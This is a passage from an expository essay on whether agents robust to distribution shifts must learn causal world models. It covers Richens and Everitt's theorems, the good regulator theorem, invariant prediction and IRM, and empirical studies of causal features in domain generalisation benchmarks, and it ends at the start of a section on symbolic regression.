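In Richens and Everitt's setting, an agent observes some variables, makes one decision D and receives a utility U that depends on D and the state of the environment. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose D from what it observes. Its regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible.

The theorem models a distribution shift as an intervention on the environment. A local intervention replaces the value v of a variable with f(v), where f does not depend on any other variable. It can fix the variable at a constant, add 3 to it, or swap 0 and 1. A mixture of local interventions picks one at random with given probabilities, which covers changes such as adding noise to a measurement.

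A local intervention can change a variable without cutting it off from its causes. In *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, Ceriscioli and Mohan give the example of a coin that decides whether someone throws a six-sided or a twelve-sided die. Someone else then adds one to the result, or changes it to 1 if it is 12, but the coin still affects the final number.

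Richens and Everitt chose these interventions because they can be described without knowing the causal graph. An instruction such as "make Y depend on X" does require knowing the graph, because it would create a loop if Y already causes X. The allowed interventions can still produce any distribution over the environment, by fixing all the variables at once and mixing over the possible settings.

The theorem needs two main assumptions:

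- The decision has no effect on any part of the environment that affects the utility. Labelling an X-ray satisfies this, since the label does not change the patient's lungs. Steering a car does not.
- The best policy depends on the distribution of the environment. Richens and Everitt call this domain dependence.

The theorem also assumes that each variable has finitely many values, that the list of variables includes every common cause, and that whoever extracts the model knows the utility function.

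### The three theorems

Theorem 1 concerns an agent that is optimal under every mixture of local interventions. For almost all environments, the agent's policies determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that affects the utility, directly or through other variables, including those the agent never observes.

Theorem 2 allows the agent to be suboptimal. If its regret is at most δ under every such shift, its policies determine an approximate causal model. The error in each probability is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The recovered graph may lack arrows for weak effects, but it contains no false ones.

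Theorem 3 is the converse. Given the causal model, one can compute an optimal policy for any utility that depends on the model's variables, under any intervention that replaces a variable's probability table without creating a loop. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, the regret is at most proportional to the error. Within this setting, recovering the true model is therefore both necessary (Theorems 1 and 2) and sufficient (Theorem 3) for robust generalisation.

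"Almost all" means all except a set with zero volume in the space of possible environments. Each environment is a point in that space, and its coordinates are its probabilities and utilities, all between 0 and 1. An environment drawn from any smooth distribution over the space therefore has zero probability of being an exception. In Richens and Everitt's example of an exception, X affects only the spread of Y, not its average, and the utility is D + Y. Changing X then affects neither expected utility nor the best decision, so we can't learn what X does from any policy.

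This condition matters for the argument about programs because the inputs to each variable in a deterministic program fully determine its value, so all the probabilities are exactly 0 or 1. Environments like that also have zero volume in the space. The theorem may still hold for many of them, but because it covers only "almost all" environments, it is not guaranteed to hold for any particular deterministic one.

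### How a bet reveals a probability

A small example shows the core of the proof. An agent bets on Y and wins one unit if it guesses correctly. Let p be the probability that Y = 1, and suppose the agent bets on 1. An observer wants to find p by watching the agent's bets, without seeing Y.

The observer introduces a shift that forces Y to be 0 with probability q and otherwise leaves it alone. The probability that Y = 1 is now (1 − q)p. An optimal agent that knows about the shift keeps betting on 1 while this is above 0.5 and bets on 0 once it is below. The switch therefore comes when

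(1 − q)p = 0.5.

If the agent switches at q = 0.375, then p = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. If the agent had first bet on 0, the observer would force Y to be 1 instead. Richens and Everitt's algorithm finds the switch by trying random values of q and recording the fraction for which the agent bets as it would if the forced outcome were certain.

To find out whether X causes Y, the observer runs the procedure twice, once with X held at 1 and once with X held at 0. In the opening example, the bets give p = 0.8 and then p = 0.2 if X causes Y. If Y causes X, they give 0.5 both times. So the agent's bets distinguish two causal graphs that no amount of observational data could distinguish.

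The full proof repeats this step, starting with the variables that directly affect the utility, then moving to their parents, and so on. For each variable, the observer fixes the values of all its possible parents, then changes them one at a time. If changing a possible parent changes the inferred probability, there is an arrow from that parent to the variable. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* describes the same induction from the agent's side. To keep control of the utility under disturbance, an agent must have learned how the utility's causes affect it, how their own causes affect them, and so on.

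Suppose the agent is allowed a regret of up to 0.1. If w is the probability that Y = 1 after the shift, a bet on 1 wins with probability w and a bet on 0 with probability 1 − w, so choosing the worse bet gives a regret of |2w − 1|. The agent may therefore switch anywhere between w = 0.45 and w = 0.55. If it switches at q = 0.375, we can now infer only that p lies between 0.45 / 0.625 = 0.72 and 0.55 / 0.625 = 0.88.

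This margin hides weak effects. Suppose moving X from 0 to 1 raised p only from 0.75 to 0.8, and the agent happened to switch at the ideal point each time. The observer would infer a range of 0.675 to 0.825 when X is 0 and 0.72 to 0.88 when X is 1. These ranges overlap, so the observer cannot conclude that X has any effect.

Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two possible decisions and two hidden binary variables. They simulated agents that picked at random whenever the worse decision stayed within the allowed regret. Even when that regret was 30 per cent of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before the shift, the procedure found the right causal structure in about 90 per cent of the environments, compared with 50 per cent for guessing the direction of the arrow. Because these agents were calculated from known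 environments, the experiment measures how well the procedure tolerates their mistakes and doesn't test whether training produces agents this robust.

### The hidden problem in transfer learning

Together with the two-graph example, the theorem limits what any learner can do with purely observational data. Suppose Y is a label, X is a feature, and the training set contains millions of pairs (X, Y) from one source. The learner can estimate their joint distribution very precisely. But low regret under every shift would reveal the direction of the arrow, and the training set does not contain that information. So no method, whether it fits a network or searches for a program, can guarantee low regret under every shift from these data without a further assumption about how causes produce effects.

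A little data from the new environment can help. Suppose someone forces Y to be 1 there, and the learner sees the new, unlabelled values of X. The proportion with X = 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.8 if Y causes X, but stays at 0.5 if X causes Y. Richens and Everitt therefore describe transfer learning (training in some environments for use in others) as containing a hidden problem of causal discovery.

They also suggest that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, because it cannot otherwise do well in all of them. However, they note that this incentive does not help if the data do not identify the model. Whether predictors built on causal features do better in new populations is a separate, empirical question.

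### Agents that know what has changed

In the theorem, the agent knows which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt illustrate this with a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but has to judge the patients' risks without experimenting on them. Doing this well requires knowing how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases affect symptoms.

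They defend the assumption by pointing out that a known shift is easier to handle than an unknown one, so any knowledge the easier task requires is also necessary for the harder one. This argument is valid, but it covers fewer agents than it first appears to. Some of the theorem's shifts hide everything the agent would normally observe. An agent that observes nothing and does not know the shift must make the same decision every time, and domain dependence implies that no single decision is always best. So an agent without advance notice can be optimal under every shift only if it collects data in each new environment. It may get some of its causal knowledge from those data, so it need not have had a causal model when training ended.

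The same assumption restricts the sufficiency result, Theorem 3, which applies only once the change is known and so does not help the baker who has yet to measure the new oven. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) considers agents that don't know what has changed. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, models a sequence of decisions in which the agent sees only part of the current state. In the causal version, the agent keeps a probability for each combination of state and possible shift and updates these probabilities as it observes more. Over a fixed number of steps, the best achievable value remains a convex, piecewise linear function of these probabilities, so standard POMDP planning methods still apply. A causal model therefore helps with unknown shifts too, though the agent may make mistakes while it works out what has changed.

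### How many shifts are enough

The theorem requires robustness to interventions on every ancestor of the utility. A narrower range of shifts can leave much of the model undetermined. Suppose X causes Y in the betting example, and the only shifts are changes to X. Let r be the probability that X = 1 after the shift. With the original numbers, the probability that Y = 1 is

0.8r + 0.2(1 − r),

so the best bet switches at r = 0.5. If Y instead copied X 90 per cent of the time, the probability would be 0.9r + 0.1(1 − r), and the switch would still come at r = 0.5. If the agent can see X before it bets, it should bet that Y equals X in both cases. An agent that believes 0.9 when the truth is 0.8 therefore behaves perfectly under every shift to X. Its behaviour reveals that X affects Y, but not how strongly.

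Richens and Everitt acknowledge that agents robust to a narrower range of shifts would yield a less complete model. Real systems face only some shifts, so the theorem doesn't establish that their robust generalisation requires recovering the true model. It also doesn't cover changes to the utility function, new variables, or selection effects, such as a hospital that admits only the most serious cases.

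Domain dependence excludes another way to be robust, in which one policy is best under every shift. An agent that learns such a policy in one environment is automatically robust, and Ceriscioli and Mohan note that it does not need a causal model. The baker who taps each loaf to hear whether it is done is robust in a similar way. This is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem includes shifts that would defeat the baker's method, such as deafening the baker or changing how finished bread sounds. But if those shifts never happen, the baker does not need to prepare for them. A cautious driving policy that slows down early on any unfamiliar track may work for a similar reason.

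### What the agent has to store

Richens and Everitt describe a robust policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that someone with complete access to the policy could compute the model from it. The agent need not contain anything that looks like a graph.

For example, an agent could follow a table with entries such as "X held at 1, Y forced to 0 with probability q: bet on 1 if q is below 0.375". The agent would look up its bets without calculating that p = 0.8, although this follows from the 0.375 threshold. The table contains enough information to work out the parts of the true model, but the agent's rule need not have corresponding parts, as recovery in structure requires.

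There is some reason to expect a learner to have more than a lookup table, because the table would be very large. A binary variable has four local interventions: leave it alone, set it to 0, set it to 1 or swap its values. Ten such variables have 4^10 = 1,048,576 combinations, before counting mixtures of interventions. A causal network in which each variable has at most two parents needs at most 40 probabilities and a list of arrows. A learner with limited memory that handled all the combinations would probably have found some compressed description, and the causal network is a very good one. This is a plausibility argument that goes beyond the theorem, and checking it would require looking inside a trained system.

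The proof also does not depend on how the agent learned its policy or what it is made of, so it applies equally to a synthesised program, a neural network and a table. Within its assumptions, the theorem supports the necessity claim, but it does not explain why programs might generalise better than networks, because any program or network that is robust to all the shifts encodes the causal model. A defender of programs would also have to show that program synthesis finds causal models more often than network training does, and the theorem has no bearing on that.

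### The good regulator theorem

The idea that successful control requires a model is much older. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby (1970) published a theorem in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady, as a thermostat does with temperature. People often cite the title as proof that any competent agent must have a model of its world.

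The mathematics proves much less than the title states. Richens and Everitt, citing a 2021 critique by John Wentworth, explain that the theorem shows only that there is an optimal regulator whose action is a fixed function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby interpret this function as a model, but a function can give the same output for every input. If a lamp is the only light in a windowless room, a regulator that always leaves the lamp on keeps the brightness steady. Its action is the same whatever the state of the weather, the building or the lamp's owner, so it carries no information about any of them.

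The theorem's standard for good regulation is also a problem. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes the regulator in the theorem as one that minimises entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the outcome is. A heating system that always keeps a bedroom at 40 degrees would meet that standard perfectly, even though the room would be far too hot.

Richens and Everitt avoid both problems by using expected utility to measure success and requiring the agent to change its behaviour when the environment changes. A constant action therefore fails, and the pattern of changes in the agent's behaviour contains the information about causes. They suggest reading their result as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem.

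### New goals instead of new environments

Richens and colleagues then kept the environment fixed and required the agent to generalise across many goals instead. The environment has finitely many states, and taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent sees the full state and can reach any state from any other. A goal is either a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible.

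Richens and colleagues prove that such a policy determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof relies on which alternative the agent pursues when given either-or goals. This is like estimating a coin's bias by asking someone who knows it to choose between "at most r heads in n tosses" and "more than r heads". The value of r at which their answer changes gives the approximate bias, and a larger n makes the estimate more precise.

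For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error bound is 0.24 when n = 11 and 0.07 when n = 101. Even a poor agent must encode a good model if its goals are long enough. With δ = 0.9, the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but the bound is again about 0.07 when n = 1,001. The guarantee is weak for rare events. With δ = 0.1 and n = 101, a transition with probability 0.001 has an error bound of almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be competent without having learned about rare events, which may be the ones that matter after a shift.

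Agents that pursue only goals settled by the next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues construct one that is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so nobody could learn anything about them from its policy.

They also ran an experiment in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, training agents on records of random behaviour. All the agents failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on worst-case competence, at least in small environments that the agent can see in full.

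The theorems about goals and environments together show that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose the state consists of two variables, X and Y, and X affects Y within the same time step. An agent that knows the joint probability of the next X and Y after each action can plan for any goal. It does not need to know which variable causes the other, and those probabilities generally do not reveal it. But if somebody forces X to be 1, the agent needs to know the causal direction to predict whether Y will change. An agent could therefore pursue new goals perfectly and still fail after a single change to the environment.

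Richens and colleagues use "contain" to mean that an agent's policy encodes a model of the environment. They prove this, but they do not claim that the agent uses the model to plan. They contrast their theorem with older representation theorems in decision theory, which assign beliefs and preferences to anyone whose choices are consistent enough. One can assign beliefs even to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing. The new theorem recovers the actual transition probabilities of the environment, which a random policy does not encode.

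### When actions change the environment

Richens and Everitt assumed that decisions do not affect the environment, which excludes most of robotics and control. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed this assumption in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, where "mediation" means that a decision affects the utility through the environment. They proved that agents which adapt to distribution shifts must still have learned the causal model, and they applied the result to sequential decisions modelled as partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). They also found conditions under which one robust agent's policies are enough to work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

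Their workshop paper on adaptive agents, which has an earlier version of the result, gives a simple example. An agent controls a garden sprinkler and knows the month, which affects the chance of rain. Both rain and the sprinkler make the grass wet. The agent gains utility when the grass is wet and loses some whenever it runs the sprinkler.

The extraction algorithm in the workshop paper requires advance knowledge of the decision's Markov blanket, which consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. It also requires all the arrows among these variables and the probabilities of the decision's direct effects. In the sprinkler example, the Markov blanket contains every other variable, so the whole graph is given from the start, along with how rain and the sprinkler wet the grass. The algorithm finds only the probabilities for the month and the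 rain. It can recover more in larger environments, where many variables lie farther from the decision.

### When nobody identifies the environment

All of these theorems treat the agent as a function that receives a label for the current shift or goal. An observer extracts the model by changing the label and watching the policy. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) removes the label for the environment. The agent still knows its goal, but it must work out which environment it is in from what it has seen and done, which it stores in some form of memory.

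Suppose a delivery robot works in two buildings with identical corridors. At a certain junction, the lift is on the left in one building and on the right in the other. The robot's current view is the same in both, so a robot that does well in both must remember something that distinguishes them. Yamin and colleagues prove a quantitative version of this. Let ε be the most value the agent may lose in either environment, g the cost of a wrong action at the junction, ρ a lower bound on the probability of reaching it, and γ^t the weight that the agent gives to rewards at that time compared with immediate ones. Define

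η = ε / (ρ · γ^t · g)

for each environment. The distance between the two distributions of memory states at the junction is then at least 1 minus the sum of the two values of η, where a distance of 0 means that the distributions are identical and 1 means that they never overlap. If the robot always reaches the junction, a wrong turn costs 1, rewards at that time count half, and the robot may lose at most 0.05, then each η is 0.1 and the distance is at least 0.8.

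This requires much less than a causal model. The robot's memory has to distinguish the buildings because the best action differs between them. If two buildings differed only in ways that never changed the best action, the robot could treat them as the same. Yamin and colleagues call such environments control-equivalent.

Recovering the environment's dynamics from the agent's memory requires a further condition: the memory must contain enough information to estimate the value of every action for an extra set of goals. These goals are chosen so that the values can be used to answer questions about the next state. Under this condition, the effects of each action can provably be decoded from the memory, at least approximately. But the condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, because a memory that can be used to answer a rich set of questions about what happens next already contains a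 model of what happens next. Without the condition, good performance in several environments guarantees only that the agent can tell them apart where its choice of action depends on which one it is in.

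## Whether causal features predict better in new populations

Richens and Everitt's theorem applies to agents that handle every shift, but a hospital that buys a diagnostic model only needs it to work on its own patients. For such cases, many researchers recommend predicting an outcome from its direct causes alone, leaving out symptoms and anything else that merely correlates with it. Such a predictor uses one part of the true causal model, the mechanism that produces the outcome. Experiments on real data can test whether it predicts better in new populations.

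### Invariant prediction

The recommendation assumes that the mechanism behind an outcome Y stays the same when other things change. The distribution of Y given all its direct causes is then the same under any intervention that doesn't change that mechanism. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016), in *Causal inference by using invariant prediction*, turned this into a method for finding causes. Their method takes data from several environments, such as hospitals, and tests for each subset of the features whether Y depends on that subset in the same way in every environment. It returns only the features that are in every subset that passes, so it seldom returns a false cause but may return none.

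Suppose Y is the severity of a disease, X1 is a patient's exposure to its cause, and X2 is a blood reading that the disease affects:

Y = X1 + N, X2 = gY + M.

X1 and the independent noise terms N and M all have mean 0 and variance 1. The disease affects the reading with strength g, which is 1 in the training data but may differ between hospitals that use different instruments.

Predicting Y by X1 leaves only N unexplained, so the mean squared error is 1 whatever the value of g. With g = 1, X1 and X2 are both estimates of Y with independent errors of variance 1, so their average has an error of only 0.5. This average is the best predictor for the training data, and ordinary regression will find it. In a hospital with a different g, its error is

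(1 − g)²/4 + (1 − g/2)² + 1/4 = (g² − 3g + 3)/2.

The table compares the two predictors with a third that gives the reading less weight, and with the best possible rule for a hospital whose g is known.

| Predictor | g = 1 | g = 0.5 | g = 0 | g = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (X1 + X2)/2 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.8·X1 + 0.4·X2 | 0.56 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.48 |
| Best rule if g is known | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 |

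The average of X1 and X2 predicts better than X1 alone when g is between about 0.38 and 2.62. The causal predictor, X1, is therefore still worse if the disease's effect on the reading is halved (g = 0.5), but better if the instrument stops responding to the disease (g = 0).

The predictor X1 has the lowest worst-case error when interventions can be arbitrarily large. For any predictor aX1 + bX2, if somebody sets X2 to m, the squared error includes b²m², which grows without limit as m grows unless b = 0. If b = 0 and somebody sets X1 to m, the error is 1 + (1 − a)²m², so a must be 1 to keep the error bounded. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, state the general result. This result requires that the features include every direct cause of the outcome and that the outcome's mechanism is the same in the new population.

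*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) presents a theorem that any predictor using spurious features must fail in some environment, while causal features suffice. The proof assumes that a feature with an unchanging relation to the outcome must be causal. But if every hospital has the same instrument, g never changes, so the blood reading has an unchanging relation to the outcome without causing it.

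### Shifts of limited size

If g must stay within a known range, a designer can choose the predictor with the smallest worst-case error over that range. For g between 0.5 and 2.5, this is the third predictor in the table, whose error never exceeds 0.8. The error of ordinary regression reaches 0.875 at both ends of the range, and the third predictor is more accurate than the causal predictor throughout. If the range includes g = 0, the causal predictor has the smallest worst-case error, because no rule can have an error below 1 at g = 0.

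Rothenhäusler and colleagues' anchor regression makes a similar compromise for shifts in the average values of variables. It adds a penalty to ordinary regression for any error that can be predicted from an "anchor" variable, such as the hospital a record came from. A heavier penalty protects against larger shifts of the kind already seen between the training hospitals, but it usually lowers accuracy on the training data. Using the method requires some indication of how large the shifts will be, and it does not generally protect against a change in a coefficient such as g.

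The last row of the table shows that using only causes is different from using the whole causal model. At g = −1 the blood reading is as informative as it was in training, if one reverses its sign. A learner given the structure and the new value of g has an error of 0.5, half that of the causal predictor. Leaving out X2 is a precaution for people who don't know how its mechanism will change.

### Invariant risk minimisation

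The method of Peters and colleagues chooses among features that somebody has already defined. This doesn't work for images, because no single pixel causes a label. Arjovsky and colleagues (2019) proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which learns the features as well. Let φ be a function that turns the input into features, w a simple predictor on top of them, and R^e the average error in training environment e. IRM solves

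minimise Σ_e R^e(w ∘ φ), subject to w being the best predictor on top of φ in every environment e.

Features whose relation to the outcome varies between environments should fail this condition, since each environment would need its own w. The condition is hard to enforce directly, so in practice IRM adds a penalty to the ordinary training error. The penalty measures how quickly the error in each environment would change if one scaled all the predictions slightly up or down.

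The standard demonstration is Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. As *On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization* describes it, the label says whether a digit is below 5, but the designers flip a quarter of the labels at random, so a classifier that recognised every digit would be right only 75 per cent of the time. In the version used by *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025), colour agrees with the label 90 per cent of the time in one training environment and 80 per cent in the other, so under ordinary training a classifier does better by relying on colour than on shape. If the colours in a test set agreed with the labels only 10 per cent of the time, a classifier that used only colour would be wrong on 90 per cent of the digits. IRM is meant to produce a classifier that relies on shape instead,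 because colour is less reliable in one training environment than in the other.

IRM can also select the wrong feature, as the disease example shows. Suppose there are two training hospitals of equal size, with g = 1 and g = 0.5. The best multiple of X2 for predicting Y is 2g/(2g² + 1), which is 2/3 in both hospitals. The predictor (2/3)X2 therefore satisfies IRM's condition, even though it ignores the cause of the disease. Its errors are 2/3 and 4/3, which have the same total as the errors for X1, so IRM does not favour either predictor. At g = −1, the predictor based on X2 has an error of 6, far worse than ordinary regression. Adding a third training hospital with any other value of g would rule out the X2 predictor.

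The older method avoids this mistake because it compares the whole distribution of the errors, whose variance doubles between the two hospitals. However, Y has the same distribution in both, so the empty set of features also passes the test, and the method returns no causes. It could identify X1 only if exposure to the cause also varied between hospitals.

*Counterfactual Supervision-Based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* gives a similar counterexample for classification. A spurious feature equals −2 in one training environment and 2 in the other, and the causal feature has the same sign as the spurious one in both. A classifier based on the spurious feature passes the tests of both IRM and a later variant that favours simpler features, but it is wrong half the time in the test environment.

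These failures come from having too few environments, or environments that are too alike. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) derives sufficient conditions for generalisation, one of which is that the training environments together cover every combination of causal and spurious factors. For cows, this would mean training on every kind of cow against every kind of background. With that much variety, a learner that was optimal in each environment would generalise without any special method. Fokoué claims that IRM recovers the causal features given sufficiently diverse environments, but users with a handful of data sets usually can't check whether theirs are diverse enough.

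### Sixteen tasks with real data

Nastl and Hardt tested the recommendation on 16 classification tasks using tables of data about people. The tasks included predicting income, unemployment, voting, hospital readmission and whether a student would answer a question correctly. Each data set divided naturally into domains, so they could train models on some domains and test them on another. In the diabetes task, for example, the domains were racial groups.

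For each task, Nastl and Hardt consulted research on the subject and sorted the features into classes. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affected the outcome and the reverse was hard to argue. A wider class, "arguably causal", also included features that plausibly affected the outcome, even if the outcome might also affect them. They called a feature anti-causal if the outcome affected it but it did not affect the outcome. Of the 25 features for diabetes, four were causal (including education and former smoking), 17 were arguably causal (including those four, obesity and diet), and six were anti-causal (including high blood pressure and heart disease).

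They then trained about 42,000 models, from ensembles of decision trees to recent neural networks, on the different sets of features. In all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, models with all the features were the most accurate both in the training domains and in the new one. Models with the arguably causal features came second, and those with only the causal features came last. In seven tasks, models with only the causal features did little more than predict the most common answer.

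In seven tasks, accuracy also dropped significantly less between domains with all features than with causal features, so greater stability can't make up for the causal features' lower accuracy there. The drop was smaller with causal features only in the task of predicting hospital deaths, because the models gave everyone the majority label. The arguably causal features were about as stable as the full set in 15 of the 16 tasks.

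In the five tasks that had anti-causal features, those features were useless on their own, and in two they did extremely badly in the new domain. Surprisingly, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five. This matches the disease example with a moderate change in g, where the blood reading is worth keeping as long as the predictor also has X1.

Methods that search for causal structure automatically did not help either. Eight tasks had enough training domains for IRM and related methods, and none of these methods outperformed ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Peters and colleagues' invariant causal prediction identified any causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt tried it.

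This is strong evidence against discarding non-causal features from data of this kind. It is weaker evidence about recovering the true model, because nobody knows all the causes of unemployment or hospital death, and the data sets record only some of them. In the two tasks based on intensive-care records, Nastl and Hardt labelled 5 of 7,491 features as causal. A predictor with five features may do badly because it has too little information, even if all five relations are stable.

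Nastl and Hardt suggest a simple reason why ordinary training does so well. Suppose the domains contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and those proportions depend only on the features. Then people with the same features have the same chance of each outcome in every domain, so the best predictor for one domain is also the best for the others. With few features and plenty of data, standard methods come close to that predictor. Such differences between domains would be frequency shifts, which a learner can handle without knowing any causes.

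They also question whether causal mechanisms are as stable as the theory assumes. Smaller classes may have improved results in Tennessee, for example, but the improvement in California was much smaller. If the effect of a cause varies between places, a predictor that uses only causes isn't guaranteed to predict well in a new place either.

### Objections about the features

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied to this study in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. They examined the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full models, using Nastl and Hardt's plots of how much each feature's relation to the outcome changed between domains. This relation changed most for many features labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, while it hardly changed for many non-causal features. They concluded that either the labels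 were wrong or unrecorded variables affected both the features and the outcome.

If either is true, the tasks didn't meet the conditions of the theory, as Nastl and Hardt also say. But the plots don't prove that the labels were wrong, because under the theory an outcome's relation to all its causes together is stable, while its relation to one cause alone can change whenever the others do. Nastl and Hardt also checked what happened if they had misclassified a single feature, and tried 500 random sets of features for each task. Almost none of these sets beat the full set. The only exceptions were in the task about students' answers, where removing the skill that a question tested improved accuracy in the new domain. That skill is clearly a cause of whether the student gets the answer right, so these exceptions don't support the claim that causal features predict better in new populations.

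Machlanski and colleagues ran a simulation to show that causal features can predict better. Some features reversed their relation to the outcome after training, and the causal predictor then did better than the one with all the features. However, their formula computes the outcome from the supposedly non-causal features as well as the causal one. If the formula describes how the outcome comes about, those features are causes whose effects reverse, which is a case the theory's guarantee does not cover. The disease example supports their point without this problem, because X2 is clearly an effect of Y.

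### Whether the benchmarks contain the right shifts

A similar dispute began earlier over images. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared many methods for generalising to new domains, including IRM, under the same conditions, and none consistently beat ordinary training on the pooled data. Their collection of data sets, DomainBed, became a standard test. Vuong and colleagues report that later comparisons with fair rules for choosing models had the same result, but that averaging several networks, or several stages in the training of one network, improves results by a large margin. They argue that averaging helps a model retain information about the causal factors, which methods that enforce invariance may discard. Averaging requires no knowledge of causes, so its success doesn't support searching for them.

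Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most domain generalization benchmarks cannot reveal the benefit of ignoring spurious features. In these benchmarks, models with higher accuracy on the training distribution also tend to have higher accuracy on the new one, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. A model that gained accuracy from a harmful shortcut would break this pattern. In the disease example, the predictor that uses the blood reading beats X1 at both g = 1 and g = 0.5, so a benchmark made up of those two hospitals would reward using the blood reading. A benchmark needs a hospital where g is below 0.38 to expose the risk. This agrees with the condition in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* that non-causal correlations must reverse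 or become sufficiently weak in the test data.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that was trained to detect collapsed lungs but learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. Patients with undiagnosed collapsed lungs have no tube, and they are the ones who most need the model to work.

The argument risks becoming circular. If a benchmark counts as valid only when shortcuts fail on it, methods that avoid shortcuts will look good on every valid benchmark. Such benchmarks can show whether a method does what its designers intended, but someone choosing a model also needs to know how often real shifts make shortcuts fail.

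Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for harmful shifts inside existing benchmarks. They trained hundreds or thousands of models for each data set and recorded which test examples each model got right. Their procedure, OODSelect, searched for a large group of test examples on which models with higher training-distribution accuracy did worse. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between training-distribution accuracy and test accuracy was 0.86 across all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a selected group of 55,000. In PACS, a set of photographs and drawings, the group they found contained only 250 of the 3,929 images.

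The procedure searches for negative correlations, so finding some is less surprising than it sounds. To guard against coincidence, Salaudeen and colleagues chose the examples with one set of models and tested the correlation on others. Random groups of examples kept the positive correlation, and picking the hardest examples produced only a weak one. The selected X-rays therefore seem to have something in common that better models handle worse. This shared property need not be a spurious feature, because *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also reverse the correlation. A hospital whose patients resembled the full test set would still do best to choose the model with the highest training-distribution accuracy.

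*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (June 2026) argues that special training methods such as IRM work best when the spurious signal is simple and changes a lot, as in Coloured MNIST, and that the subtler shifts in DomainBed are less favourable. Even on Coloured MNIST the advantage was modest. With 500 training examples, IRM reached 72 per cent accuracy on the shifted test, compared with 69 per cent for ordinary training and 82 per cent for a model that saw the digits without colour. IRM's three-point lead over ordinary training is not much larger than the variation between runs. With 2,000 examples, the figures were 91, 90 and 93 per cent. These exceed the 75 per cent ceiling of the usual version of Coloured MNIST, so the labels must have been less noisy.

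### A few labelled cases from the new population

So far the learner has had no outcomes from the new population, but a hospital can often collect some. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) ask when causal knowledge still helps then. In their example, a model predicts skin cancer from two groups of causes and two groups of symptoms. People in the new population have different skin tones, which changes how the first group of symptoms appears, but nobody knows whether the second group has changed too. Causal knowledge therefore leaves two candidate predictors, one that uses only the causes and one that also uses the second group of symptoms. The hospital can train both on the large old data set and choose between them using its few cases from the new population.

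For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of labelled cases needed for this choice is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the candidates' errors in the new population. With fewer cases, no algorithm can reliably match the better candidate. In the disease example, X1 and (X1 + X2)/2 have errors of 1 and 3.5 at g = −1, so a few patients would be enough to show which is better. At g = 0.4 the errors are 1 and 0.98, so the choice would need roughly a hundred times as many patients, but choosing wrongly would add only 0.02 to the error.

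Large shifts tend to produce large differences of this kind, so Kostin and colleagues expect causal knowledge to be most useful when the shift is large. Under the right conditions, it lets the hospital get an accurate predictor from far fewer new cases, because the hospital only has to choose from a short list of predictors instead of estimating every coefficient again. The list can include predictors that use symptoms, so the hospital doesn't have to decide in advance to use only causes.

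## Extrapolation with learned equations and with neural networks

Equations make cleaner tests than hospital or income data because an experimenter can generate data from a known equation, then check separately whether a learner finds that equation and how well it extrapolates. To extrapolate is to predict outside the range of the training data.

### How symbolic regression works

Symbolic regression is program synthesis for formulas. It searches for both the form of a formula and its coefficients, whereas ordinary regression assumes a form, such as a straight line, and fits only the coefficients.

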